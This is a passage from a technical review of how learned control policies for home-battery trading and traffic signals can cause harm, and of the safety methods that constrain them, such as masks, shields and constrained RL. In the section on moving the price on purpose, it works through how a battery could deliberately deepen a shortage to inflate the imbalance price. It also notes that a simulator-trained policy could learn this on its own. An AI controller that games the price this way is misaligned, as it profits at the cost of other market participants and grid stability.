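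Some limits on the battery apply whatever the policy requests. The Ghent group's software sends a requested power level to the home battery's own energy management system, which carries out the request, so the software does not control the cells itself. A battery management system typically measures voltage, current and temperature, and reduces the power or disconnects the battery when a reading leaves the permitted range. If it works properly, it prevents overcharging, excessive discharging, excessive current and operation at dangerous temperatures.

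The battery management system does not check prices. Buying at €1,000 per MWh is electrically no different from buying at €10, so the system allows both. It also permits six cycles a day if each stays within its limits. It may not enforce the Ghent researchers' 10% floor on the state of charge, which may be stricter than the manufacturer's limit. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists battery management among the applications where a controller has to avoid unsafe states at every step, so an owner with stricter limits has to enforce them separately.

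Ghione and colleagues warn that unsafe actions could degrade a battery or cause system failures. This is a general warning, not a report of an accident, so it is not evidence that a trading policy has ever caused a battery fire.

### When everyone corrects the same imbalance

A company that reacts to the imbalance price usually helps the grid, but if too many companies react at once, they can overshoot and turn a surplus into a shortage. Delays make this worse. The published figures are a few minutes old, so the batteries keep charging after the surplus has gone, while the operator's slower reserves are still cutting production.

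Dutch grid operators have observed swings of this kind. TenneT publishes the state of the national balance every minute so that companies can help correct it. In March 2025, Netbeheer Nederland, which represents the country's grid operators, told the regulator that fast reactions to this signal were turning surpluses into shortages and back. Between 8:00 and 10:00 one morning, the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 GW while four large sites rapidly switched on and off. The average swing within a quarter-hour grew from about 40 MW in late 2023 to 60 MW in the summer of 2024. The swings affected the grid frequency across Europe, and TenneT's foreign counterparts complained repeatedly.

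The fast reactions occurred mainly when prices for reducing supply were low. Wind and solar farms can respond to those prices too, so the data do not show that batteries were responsible, let alone learned policies. Two Dutch industry associations accepted that the swings were a problem but said that nobody knew exactly where they came from. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, attributes them to the sudden, widespread use of imbalance trading by companies such as Zonneplan, which controls large numbers of home batteries.

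TenneT first responded by delaying publication of its signal. The delay has been five minutes since 3 December 2024, which TenneT said had helped but not enough. The grid operators then proposed that units responding to the signal change their power by at most 20% of capacity per minute. A 4 MW battery would then need ten minutes, most of a quarter-hour, to go from full charging to full discharging. The associations doubted that anyone could enforce the limit and argued that fast response was a strength of batteries. In January 2026, the operators withdrew the proposal and promised a broader one within the year, according to Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026). A policy that learned to switch instantly on fresh data could lose much of its value under such rules.

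The swings also hurt the battery owners who contribute to them. When TenneT has to both raise and reduce supply within the same quarter-hour, the prices for surpluses and shortages move further apart than usual, and a battery can lose money whichever way it deviates. On extreme days, TenneT had to do both in as many as 75% of quarter-hours. RVO (2025), the Dutch government's enterprise agency, found that imbalance trading was the only profitable business model of three for home batteries, but questioned its future because such quarter-hours were becoming more common.

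Battery trading could also overload local cables. CE Delft's *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025), an exploratory study by a Dutch consultancy, warns of sudden peaks on neighbourhood grids when many devices follow the same short-term price. This could happen even while the batteries are helping to balance the national grid.

The evidence of overshooting in Belgium comes from a model in which Bruninx and colleagues added simulated batteries to 2023 market data and let the batteries' reactions change the price. With 200 MW of batteries, the operator's balancing costs fell by about 12.5%. Beyond that, costs rose again, and from 450 MW they were higher than with no added batteries. The owners still made a profit at 450 MW, so they had no financial reason to stop.

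Each owner's bill depends on the average imbalance over a quarter-hour, which hid much of the problem. As more batteries took part, the imbalance swung more from minute to minute, but the swings cancelled out and the average hardly changed. The grid operator still has to correct those swings. With a different price formula, costs were lower from 300 MW upwards, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The model left out reserves shared with other countries. Its batteries also followed simple price thresholds, so learned policies could behave better or worse.

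Belgium now has enough batteries for this to matter. According to oEnergetice.cz's *Batteries are no longer just an add-on*, Belgian batteries supplied up to 640 MW in one hour on 11 August 2026, compared with a few tens of megawatts in early 2025. Many of them may be trading in other markets, so Belgium may not have passed the model's 450 MW threshold. In Sweden, overshooting is still a risk to plan for. Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026) lists overreaction among the possible downsides of publishing balancing prices close to real time.

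### Moving the price on purpose

The mismatch between minutes and quarter-hours also makes manipulation possible, as *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (2025) shows in case studies of Belgium and the Netherlands. Events within the quarter-hour determine the imbalance price, but a company pays or earns that price on its total deviation over the quarter-hour.

Such a strategy could work under the Belgian formula because the most expensive manually activated reserve can set the price for the entire quarter-hour. Suppose the country is 300 MW short and the price is set to be €200 per MWh. A company with 100 MW of batteries could discharge for all 15 minutes, deliver 25 MWh and earn €5,000. Instead, it charges for the first three minutes, which deepens the shortage and makes Elia activate a reserve that costs €500 per MWh. It then discharges for the other twelve minutes.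 It delivers only 15 MWh net but earns €7,500, and every other company that is short pays the higher price too.

The study shows that such strategies are possible, but not that anyone has used them. TenneT agreed that publishing its balance figures without delay could reduce overshooting, but it declined to do so because it feared that companies would use the data to create imbalances deliberately.

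Elia reported in its April 2025 design note that the imbalance price did not accurately reflect average system conditions in nearly one in ten quarter-hours of 2023. This is a flaw in the price signal, not evidence of manipulation, but it means that a policy can worsen the grid's imbalance just by following the price. A policy trained on recorded prices cannot learn to manipulate them, because its actions never change the recording, but one trained in a simulator that recalculates the price after every action could learn to do so without anyone intending it.

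## What can a bad traffic signal policy cost?

A bad signal policy mostly delays road users. It can also make crashes more likely, leave pedestrians waiting, and hold up an ambulance. Separate equipment at the intersection normally prevents the policy from giving two conflicting streams of traffic a green light at the same time.

### How the signal cabinet prevents conflicting greens

FHWA's *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* describes the equipment in the cabinet at each intersection. A small computer called the controller selects and times the signals, and electronic switches turn the lamps on and off accordingly. A separate device called the conflict monitor checks for faults.

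If a learned policy can only request phases, as in LemgoRL, it cannot change the yellow and all-red intervals. Wisconsin DOT's *Highway Traffic Signals*, the state's edition of the national manual, allows little variation in them. A steady yellow must follow almost every green, and its length must not change from cycle to cycle within a timing plan. The controller also may not shorten or skip the all-red interval from cycle to cycle, with a narrow exception for some left turns. It may lengthen the interval when a detector registers a vehicle likely to run the red light.

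The conflict monitor can check for conflicting signals, short or missing clearance intervals, abnormal voltages, and the loss of the signal that shows the controller is working. If it detects a fault, it overrides the controller and switches the intersection to flashing red. The Texas transportation department's *Flashing Operation* also prescribes flashing red on all approaches after a malfunction. Drivers must then proceed as they would at a stop sign. Under the Wisconsin rules, the flashing must continue even if someone removes both the controller and the monitor. The flashing lasts until a technician can fix the problem, according to Jefferson County's public help page *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic*.

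The fault response creates its own hazards and delays. A planned change to flashing has to wait for a suitable point in the signal sequence, but the monitor can trigger flashing at any moment, so a driver approaching a green light may suddenly face a flashing red. The pedestrian signals go dark. Every driver has to stop, which sharply reduces the traffic the intersection can handle. If a faulty policy somehow cut an all-red interval short, it would probably cause hours of congestion rather than a collision.

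The protection has gaps. Jefferson County notes that strong winds or an accident can turn a signal head so that its green light faces the wrong road. The monitor would not detect this because the circuits would appear normal. For temporary and portable signals, FHWA's *Interpretation Letter 4(09)-10(I)* (2011) recommends a conflict monitor but lets agencies use other means if they can justify them.

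The monitor also permits some displays that are legal but risky. On an ordinary green light, drivers may turn left after yielding to oncoming traffic. *SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) cites federal guidance that treats such turns as unsafe if the oncoming traffic is fast, with a threshold of 45 mph. A policy that can show a separate left-turn arrow may save time by allowing these riskier turns instead. In the paper's simulations, existing learned policies caused more collisions than conventional controllers.

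### The starved side road

The monitor does not check whether a green light is useful or fair, so a badly chosen reward can leave drivers on one road waiting indefinitely. Suppose a main road is so busy that one vehicle crosses the stop line every two seconds while the light is green, and one car is waiting on the side road. The yellow and all-red intervals for switching to the side road and back take eight seconds, and the car itself takes two, so letting it through takes ten seconds of green from the main road.

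In those ten seconds, five vehicles would have left the main road. If the policy earns one point for each vehicle that gets through, it gets one point for serving the side road and five for leaving the light unchanged, so it leaves the light unchanged. Ten seconds later the main road is still full, and the policy makes the same choice again.

A longer queue on the side road does not help. Let $T$ be the time taken from the main road, $L$ the part of it lost to yellow and all-red, and $h$ the time between departing vehicles. If both roads have one lane, the gain from switching is

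$$\frac{T-L}{h} - \frac{T}{h} = -\frac{L}{h}$$

With $L = 8$ and $h = 2$, each switch reduces the number of vehicles discharged by four. For example, clearing twenty cars from the side road takes 48 seconds, in which 24 could have left the main road. The policy therefore has no incentive to switch until the main road's queue runs out or a maximum-wait rule forces it to. If that rule allows two minutes, a driver who arrives just after the light turns red can wait the full two minutes.

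In the survey that Chen and colleagues use, only 4% of the papers reward throughput, the number of vehicles served, while 30% base the reward on queue lengths. But penalising the total queue or total waiting time leads to the same behaviour here, because it also counts every car equally. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) points out that the number of waiting vehicles, summed over time, equals the total waiting time of all vehicles.

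The method in that paper adds a penalty when service to two conflicting flows becomes too unequal. A larger penalty makes service more equal but reduces total throughput. Actuated control limits the imbalance more crudely, with a maximum green time.

The choice of measure can also hide long waits. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) studies the control of robotic vehicles, but its two fairness measures would work for signals too. One is the 99th percentile of waiting times, which only 1% of vehicles exceed. The other is maximum starvation, the longest period in which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds.

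If ten cars an hour use the side road in the example and each is served separately, the main road still discharges 1,750 cars an hour. Side-road drivers are then 0.6% of all drivers, so the 99th-percentile wait is that of a main-road driver. Maximum starvation would reflect the side road's long waits, however few cars use it.

### Blocked intersections and erratic changes

A policy rewarded for each car that departs can also cause a jam. Suppose the street between two signals has room for 20 cars per lane and the far signal is red. A green light at the near signal fills the street in 40 seconds and earns the policy 20 points per lane. If the light stays green, the next cars may stop in the middle of the intersection and block cross traffic even when it has a green light.

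The risk is greatest when the controller cannot observe the exit road. According to Chen and colleagues, a sizeable minority of papers give each controller only the state of its own intersection. Max-pressure control avoids much of the problem by using measurements from the exit road, and a learned policy can use the same measurements if the detectors exist. The example shows how a jam could arise, but it is not evidence that a learned policy has caused one on a real street.

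Erratic phase changes are a different problem. Du and colleagues distinguish policies that adjust the length of each phase in a fixed order from policies that can pick any phase at each step. Picking any phase is more flexible, but regular drivers who expect the familiar sequence may start moving before their light changes. More frequent changes also force more approaching drivers to decide whether to brake or continue.

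Frequent signal changes also waste time. A two-phase signal with a 90-second cycle changes 80 times an hour. If each change takes six seconds of yellow and all-red, no direction has a green for 13% of the hour. A policy that switches every 20 seconds makes 180 changes an hour, which raises that share to 30%.

Simulations by Sabra and colleagues, summarised in FHWA's *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (2021), provide evidence that signal timing affects risk. Cycle length had the largest effect on the number of conflicts (near misses between vehicles), and the order of phases also had an effect. The simulations did not measure how surprised drivers were.

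Real drivers can also respond badly to changes that look helpful. Wisconsin DOT bans flashing greens and vehicle countdowns that warn of an approaching yellow because research found that they increase crashes. A simulator can reveal this kind of harm only if its simulated drivers react to signals as real drivers do.

### Pedestrians need more time than cars

Pedestrians crossing the main road usually walk while the side road has green, so a policy that rarely gives the side road green may also leave them waiting. They also need a much longer phase than a single car does. Wisconsin DOT recommends a walk signal of at least seven seconds, although four may be enough at quiet crossings. Someone who steps off the kerb just as the walk signal ends should still have time to cross at 3.5 feet per second.

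For a road 60 feet wide, that means 24 seconds in total, with 7 seconds of walk signal and 17 seconds of clearance. Part of the clearance can run during the yellow and all-red intervals. On the saturated main road from the example, twelve vehicles could pass in 24 seconds of green. A policy rewarded for vehicles has even less incentive to serve a pedestrian than to serve a car.

If the controller times the pedestrian signals, the policy can delay a crossing but cannot shorten the time allowed for it. A policy that sets green times directly could do both. Even the standard timing is too short for some people. Someone who walks at 2.5 feet per second and starts at the last moment would still be 17 feet from the far kerb when the clearance time ended. The manual advises engineers to assume a slower walking speed where such pedestrians regularly cross. A policy trained only on vehicle counts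 lacks the information to make that adjustment.

### Ambulances stuck behind a queue

Many signals have a separate system, called preemption, that gives an approaching fire engine or ambulance a green light. It overrides the normal signal program and would also override a learned policy. The yellow and all-red intervals keep their full length during the change, but the controller may shorten or omit the walk signal. Trains have priority over emergency vehicles, and a special sequence can clear cars off the tracks before a train arrives.

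Even with preemption, an ambulance can be delayed by a queue that the policy let build up earlier. If fifteen cars are ahead of the ambulance and it cannot pass them, they need about 30 seconds of green to clear. When preemption ends, the policy regains control of an intersection whose queues may look unlike anything in its training. Without preemption, the policy can also leave the ambulance at a red light, because a vehicle count does not distinguish it from other vehicles. Most simulations leave out emergency vehicles, according to Chen and colleagues, so there is little evidence on how long these delays would be.

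### Bad decisions after a detector fails

A failed detector may report an empty lane while cars are queuing in it. A policy trained to reduce queues may then leave that road on red. If the detector reports a vehicle all the time, the policy may keep giving green to an empty road. The conflict monitor does not intervene in either case because every signal display is legal.

Conventional actuated signals have the same weakness, since they skip a phase when they detect nobody. Engineers can work around it by setting the phase to "recall", which makes the controller serve that phase even when nobody is detected. A learned policy needs an equivalent. A maximum-wait rule helps only if it counts from the last green. If it counts from when the detector registers a car, a dead detector disables the rule too.

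A long run of zeros from a busy road may also be out of distribution for a policy trained with perfect detectors, which would make its response to the other roads hard to predict. Chen and colleagues consider a strategy for detector failure necessary before deployment.

### Crashes after the switch to adaptive signals

Chen and colleagues knew of no deployed RL signal controller in 2022, so the crash evidence comes from older adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS, which use conventional optimisation to adjust signal timings to measured traffic. The 2021 FHWA report analysed crash data from three states and reviewed earlier studies.

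| Place | Study design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Before and after at 45 adaptive intersections, compared with 42 others | No reliable change |
| Texas | Before and after, no comparison group | 44% fewer rear-end crashes, no other change detected |
| Virginia | Before and after, no comparison group | 13% fewer crashes, 36% fewer fatal and severe crashes |
| Michigan | Adaptive intersections compared with similar ones elsewhere in the state, 498 in total | 19% fewer angle crashes, more non-serious injuries, no significant fall in fatal or incapacitating ones |
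| Surrey, Canada | Video before and after at two intersections | 16–69% more conflicts, and longer travel times |

The best results came from Texas and Virginia, where the researchers had no comparison group. They extended the earlier trend and checked for a break when the new signals arrived. If something else changed at about the same time, such as speed enforcement, its effect could be mistaken for that of the signals. Florida had the strongest study design of the three states. One statistical method suggested that crashes increased there, but a more robust method did not confirm it. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, *Comparison of safety effect estimates from propensity scores-potential outcomes framework* found that the choice of method made no statistically significant difference across 338 intersections.

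The results from Surrey suggest that an adaptive system can make traffic both slower and riskier, though the study covered only two intersections and counted conflicts rather than crashes. Together, the studies don't show that adaptive control reliably reduces crashes, and they provide little evidence about a learned policy that switches phases more freely.

### Does bad signal timing cause a quarter of US crashes?

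*SafeLight* claims in its abstract, without citing a source, that roughly a quarter of US road accidents happen at intersections "due to problematic signal timing". Its introduction cites federal publications for different figures: more than half of fatal and injury crashes happen at or near intersections, and about a third of intersection deaths happen at signalised ones.

Those figures describe where crashes happen, not what caused them. Du and colleagues add that many of the deaths at signalised intersections involve red-light running or improper left turns, which better timing could reduce, but this is a much weaker claim than the causal one. A driver who runs a red light while looking at a phone may crash at a signal, but not because of its timing. FHWA's estimate that well-timed yellow intervals reduce crashes by 8–14% also suggests a more modest effect. The sources cited in the introduction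 therefore do not support the causal wording, and the source of the figure of a quarter remains untraced.

### Who bears the risk

A battery owner usually chooses the trading policy, collects the profits and bears most of the losses. An owner who dislikes the risk can switch the policy off.

A city or highway agency selects the signal policy, and drivers, cyclists and pedestrians have to obey it. Some can take another route, but a person who lives on the side road may not have one. Unlike a loss from energy trading, a serious injury can't be fully compensated with money.

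The people who gain may also be different from the people who lose. Suppose a new policy saves each of the 1,750 main-road drivers three seconds and makes each of the ten side-road drivers wait 100 seconds longer. It saves about 88 minutes in total and adds about 17, which is a clear improvement in total delay, but the side-road drivers get nothing in return. Those who make the same trip every day have the longer wait each time.

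In its letter on temporary signals, FHWA states that the highway agency, not the manufacturer, must decide whether a protection is adequate and defend its reasons if someone sues. An agency would struggle to defend a policy using only its average delay. A fairer test is whether drivers on each approach and pedestrians at each crossing do no worse than under the old controller.

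## How are learned policies kept from unsafe actions?

A program can check actions against hard limits before they take effect, but a ruinous trade doesn't break those limits, so researchers also change how the policy learns. These methods give guarantees of different strengths. Krasowski and colleagues call a guarantee hard if it holds at every step, in both training and operation, and probabilistic if an unsafe action can occasionally occur. Soft constraints only make unsafe actions less likely.

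### Masks and shields

A mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. A shield lets the policy propose any action and replaces the proposal if it breaks a rule. Both need a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if a program can verify that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. With a mask, the policy takes the best of the verified actions:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a:\ \varphi(s_t,a)=1} Q(s_t,a)$$

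Suppose an intersection has four phases: A for north–south traffic going straight, B for north–south left turns, C for east–west traffic going straight, and D for east–west left turns. Each phase must stay green for at least 10 seconds, and the signal program forbids switching directly from A to D. Phase A is green. The policy's Q-values are −40 for staying in A, −46 for switching to B, −33 for C and −31 for D, and for simplicity they don't change.

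1. Six seconds into the green, the minimum has not passed, so the mask permits only A. The policy would prefer D, but A stays green.
2. At 10 seconds, the mask permits A, B and C. D still has the highest Q-value, but the switch from A is forbidden, so the policy takes C, the best of the rest.
3. The signal controller runs four seconds of yellow and two of all-red. The mask blocks every new request during this time.
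4. C turns green at 16 seconds and stays green until at least 26.

A shield that ignores forbidden requests, as in LemgoRL, would instead leave A green at 10 seconds, although the policy rates C higher. Krasowski and colleagues describe other replacements: a random safe action, an action chosen by a separate fail-safe controller, or the safe action closest to the one proposed. "Closest" has a clear meaning for battery power but not for signal phases. For example, discharging the Ghent battery for one step from 11% would take it to 9.2%, below the 10% floor. If the policy proposes this, idling is the closest safe action of the three available.

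A shield sometimes has to check further ahead than the next moment. Suppose the side road may wait at most 120 seconds for a green. If the controller first switches to some other phase, the side road must wait another 22 seconds: six of yellow and all-red, ten of minimum green, and six more of yellow and all-red. The shield therefore has to block such a switch once the side road has waited 98 seconds. If it acted only at 120 seconds, it might have to violate the minimum green to meet the maximum wait. Krasowski and colleagues prevent this kind of conflict by verifying an action as safe only if a safe action is still available in every state it can lead to.

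If the safety model is accurate, masks and shields guarantee that even a bad policy's actions follow the programmed rules, but they don't cover hazards those rules leave out. In tests with a simulated pendulum and drone, Krasowski and colleagues found that masks and shields prevented every violation. Training also went better when the policy lost some reward each time the safety check intervened.

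The battery counterpart is a limit on daily cycles. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning-based Energy Arbitrage Strategies in Imbalance Settlement Mechanism* simulates a 1 MW, 2 MWh battery on Belgian prices from 2022, with a limit of 1.1 cycles a day. If $u_t$ is the power the policy requests and $n_t$ the number of cycles used so far that day, the battery receives

$$a_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u_t < 0 \text{ and } n_t > 1.1 \\ u_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

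The shield blocks discharging once the cycle count passes the limit of 1.1, so the battery can exceed the limit by at most one step, or 0.008 cycles. The count is also part of the policy's state, so the policy can learn to save cycles for large price swings. On one test day in March 2022, the policy without a limit traded on even small fluctuations, while the policy with the limit mostly waited for larger ones.

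With the best-performing algorithm, the limit cut the battery's use from 3.6 cycles a day to 0.9 and its profit from €1,149 a day to €486. Profit per cycle rose from €314 to €542, but the 2.7 cycles lost each day had earned about €245 each. The limit therefore pays only if a cycle costs the owner more than that, or if exceeding it would void the manufacturer's guarantee. At the wear cost assumed earlier, €42 per MWh of capacity, a cycle of this battery would cost only about €83, so wear alone would not justify the limit, but a shield would still enforce it.

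### Constrained optimisation

Some limits apply to an average, so no single action breaks them. Constrained optimisation builds such a limit into training:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le b$$

The usual method turns the limit into a price. It subtracts $\lambda(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] - b)$ from the return, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the charge for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

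$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\hat{C} - b)\right)$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the average cost measured in recent episodes, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Suppose the limit is an average of 1.1 cycles a day, $\alpha$ is 20, and $\lambda$ starts at zero. A policy that averages 3.6 cycles a day raises $\lambda$ to 20 × (3.6 − 1.1) = 50. Each cycle now lowers the reward by €50, so the policy stops making trades that earn less than €50 per cycle. If it then averages 2.6 cycles, $\lambda$ rises by another 30 to 80. $\lambda$ keeps rising until average use falls to the limit, and it decreases if use falls below the limit.

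Constrained RL needs no model of the battery or the intersection, since the policy learns the consequences of its actions from experience. But it may break the limit throughout training. Even a successfully trained policy keeps to the limit only on average, so it could run three cycles on one day and none on the next two. It may also exceed the limit in a year with larger price swings, because training tuned $\lambda$ to the old prices. For these reasons, Krasowski and colleagues classify constrained RL as a soft method. Karimi Madahi and colleagues also object that a company has to retrain the policy if it changes its limit even slightly.

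If $\lambda$ is fixed, someone has to guess the right weight between safety and performance. Du and colleagues tested a fixed weight for traffic signals. It kept collisions low when the phases followed a fixed order, but not when the policy could pick any phase. They conclude that such weights have to be tuned for each setting.

### Distributional RL for rare losses

A Q-value is an average, so it can hide a rare large loss. Distributional RL instead estimates how likely each possible return is. The network of Karimi Madahi and colleagues, for example, assigns probabilities to 51 evenly spaced returns between a fixed minimum and maximum. The policy can then weigh the average return $Z$ against its lower tail:

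$$\mathbb{E}[Z(s,a)] + \beta\,\text{VaR}_{0.1}[Z(s,a)]$$

Value at risk (VaR) here is the 10th percentile of the return, and $\beta$ is its weight when it is added to the average return. Suppose that selling now earns a guaranteed €100, while waiting has a 90% chance of earning €150 and a 10% chance of losing €200. Waiting has the higher average return, at €115. But its 10th percentile is −€200, so with $\beta = 0.3$ waiting scores 115 − 60 = 55. Selling scores 100 + 30 = 130, so the policy sells.

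The Ghent researchers trained policies with four values of $\beta$ for the 1 MW battery, without a cycle limit:

| Weight on risk ($\beta$) | Profit (€/day) | Cycles per day | 10th percentile of hourly profit (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148.5 | 3.6 | −71.0 |
| 0.3 | 796.7 | 2.0 | −48.5 |
| 1 | 593.9 | 1.25 | −32.5 |
| 3 | 518.9 | 1.0 | −24.7 |

The most cautious policy earned 55% less than the risk-neutral one. It idled more when the final price was hard to predict, and it kept some energy in the battery in case the price rose. Its losses in bad hours were also much smaller, though the real benefit is probably smaller than the table shows. An hour of charging counts as a loss because the revenue comes later. The battery charges for about eight hours a day at 3.6 cycles, but just over two hours at one cycle. A policy that trades less therefore has fewer negative hours, even if its trades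 are no safer.

Value at risk also does not measure how bad the worst tenth of cases are. If a price of −€15,000 per MWh occurs in one hour out of a thousand, the 10th percentile barely changes. Conditional value at risk would include such an hour in its average, but only if the network can represent the loss. In this study, the lowest return the network could represent was −5,000. If that figure is in euros, the range excludes the €18,750 that a 1 MW battery would have lost by discharging through the Easter Monday prices of 2026.

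Distributional RL can raise profit even when the policy ignores risk. On the 2022 prices, a distributional deep Q-network (DQN) earned 17% more than an ordinary DQN. The researchers attribute this to more stable training and less overestimation of Q-values.

### Correcting a trained policy

Even the distributional policy made the errors at rare prices described earlier, such as idling above €1,000 per MWh. Karimi Madahi and colleagues left this policy as it was and trained a smaller network, the student, to copy it with corrections. The student has to learn three properties:

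- It charges when the indicative price is −€500 per MWh or lower.
- It discharges when the indicative price is €1,500 or higher.
- It responds monotonically to price and state of charge. If it charges at €80 with the battery half full, it must also charge at €60 with the battery 40% full, provided that the time and month are the same.

For each state, the student first produces raw probabilities $\pi'$ for charging, idling and discharging. An extra layer then solves a small convex optimisation problem to find the corrected policy $\pi$, which satisfies the properties while changing these probabilities as little as possible. Because the problem is convex, the solver can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution. Training can also backpropagate through the solution to update the student's weights.

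In a simplified example, the price is €1,600 and the student's raw probabilities are 30% for charging, 50% for idling and 20% for discharging. Discharging has to become the most likely action. The smallest change, measured by squared differences, leaves charging at 30% and moves idling and discharging to about 35% each, with discharging slightly higher.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

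$$\mathcal{L} = \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. The first term keeps the corrected student close to the original policy $\mu$. The second term trains the student to produce raw probabilities that need no correction. In the example, the second term is about 0.066. If the original policy has the same probabilities as the raw student, the first divergence is about 0.071, but the researchers set its weight $\omega$ to 0.0001, so it adds almost nothing to the loss. Training therefore favors the second term when the two conflict. With a larger $\omega$, the student violated the properties more often.

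The layer is too slow to use conveniently in operation, so the researchers drop it after training and run the student on its raw probabilities. The student therefore learns the three properties, but they are not guaranteed. To check them, the researchers mapped the student's actions for several months and times of day, and the strange regions no longer appeared.

An owner could check much more than that. The controller makes 720 decisions a day, so there are only 8,640 combinations of time and month. With 100 charge levels and 100 prices, that makes about 86 million states, and testing them all is feasible for such a small network. Enforcing the two price rules is even easier, since a shield can do it with two lines of code.

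The profits on the test days were as follows:

| Controller | Profit (€/day per MWh of capacity) |
|---|---|
| Price thresholds | 341.1 |
| DQN | 413.1 |
| Distributional DQN | 450.9 |
| Distributional DQN after correction | 465.2 |

The correction raised profit by 3.2%, or about €114 a day for the 8 MWh battery. Prices almost never reached the levels where the first two properties apply, so most of the gain probably came from the monotonic response. On 29 September 2023, for example, the corrected policy charged continuously from 8:00 to 10:00, while the original mostly idled. Copying a network into a smaller one can alone improve its behaviour in unfamiliar states. The researchers did not report results for a smaller network trained without the extra layer, so the effects of the copying and the layer are hard to separate.

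The test days came from the same months as the training days, so the comparison does not show whether the corrections would still work in a year with different prices. The group also ran the corrected policy on a home battery for a week.

The method's main advantage is that it makes limits easy to change. Training the student takes only 600 passes over its data, far less work than training the original policy. A company with a different attitude to risk can therefore keep the original policy and retrain only the student.

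### SafeLight: road-safety rules around a learned policy

For traffic signals, Du and colleagues use residual learning, in which a hand-written component corrects the output of a learned one. In SafeLight, the hand-written component applies the federal left-turn guidance described earlier. If the policy permits left turns after yielding when the guidance treats them as unsafe, SafeLight changes the left-turn signal to red, and drivers wait for a phase with a protected left turn. It leaves safe actions unchanged, so this version is effectively a shield.

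Two other versions apply the same rules during training, one by adding a penalty to the loss and the other by adding it to the reward. The penalty depends on how far the policy's preferences are from the action the rules recommend. Both are soft constraints, because nothing blocks an unsafe action after training.

Du and colleagues compared the versions in SUMO. To make collisions frequent, they raised the probability that simulated drivers ignore vehicles already in the intersection. The table gives averages over ten runs at an invented intersection, where the learned policies could pick any phase. Delay is in seconds.

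| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy without safety rules | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| SafeLight, rules correct the action | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| SafeLight, penalty in the loss | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| SafeLight, penalty in the reward | 16.60 | 0.0 |
| Fixed weighting of safety and delay in the reward | 20.02 | 0.8 |
| Fixed weighting of separate Q-values | 25.47 | 7.3 |
| Fixed-time control | 27.38 | 7.0 |

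Correcting the action removed 99% of the learned policy's collisions. It also increased delay by 55%, though delay was still 39% lower than under fixed-time control. In tests with another learning algorithm, the same version reduced collisions by 94% at the invented intersection and by 86% at a simulated one from Cologne. None of these tests included actuated control, so they do not show whether a city with good actuated signals would gain anything.

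The version with a penalty in the reward had no collisions, while the version that corrects the action averaged 0.2 over ten runs. That average amounts to only two collisions, too few to show that the penalty version is safer. If both versions were equally safe, there would be an even chance that both collisions happened to the same one. The penalty version also has no rule to stop an unsafe action when the traffic is unlike anything in its training.

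Du and colleagues expected the correction to prevent every collision by design, so they examined the ones that still occurred. In one case, a driver turned left on green while an oncoming car drove through on yellow. In another, a car entered on yellow and was still in the intersection when the signal turned red and conflicting traffic arrived. The correction had enforced SafeLight's rules, but these covered left turns and not the length of the yellow and all-red intervals, so some collisions were still possible.

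### Learning cautiously from recorded data

Offline RL learns a policy from recorded data without trying actions on the live system. The main danger is that the policy will choose an action that appears valuable only because the records contain few examples of it. Pessimistic methods therefore lower the estimated value of such actions.

Kunjir and Chawla (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, introduced a pessimistic method called A-DAC. To estimate the reward of an action, it averages the rewards of the $k$ most similar records and subtracts a penalty for their distance:

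$$\tilde{R}(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(r_i - r_{\max}\, d_i\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance between the current state and record $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the $k$ records. The penalty is therefore largest when a distant record has a high reward.

Kunjir and Chawla illustrate this with six records from a simple intersection, where the reward is the number of vehicles that get through. With two vehicles on the north–south road and three on the east–west road, plain averaging gives a reward of 2.67 for a north–south green and 2 for an east–west green. The higher figure comes partly from a record with six north–south vehicles. The penalty lowers the estimates to 1.58 and 1.53, which are almost equal. With one vehicle on the north–south road and four on the east–west road, plain averaging still chooses north–south, while A-DAC chooses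 east–west.

They also prove a bound on how far A-DAC's policy can fall short of the best possible one. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V^{\tilde{\pi}} \ge V^{*} - \frac{2\varepsilon_s + \bar{d}_{\max} R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $V^{\tilde{\pi}}$ and $V^{*}$ are the expected returns of the two policies, $\varepsilon_s$ is the error from averaging only a few records, $\bar{d}_{\max}$ is the largest average distance to those records, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. No return can exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so an average distance of 0.1 alone allows a loss of 10% of that maximum. In the experiments, Kunjir and Chawla let the method use records up to a distance of 0.8, so the bound could be very loose.

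The proof also assumes that similar states have similar Q-values. This is plausible for most queues, but perhaps not for a nearly full street, where one more car can block the intersection behind it.

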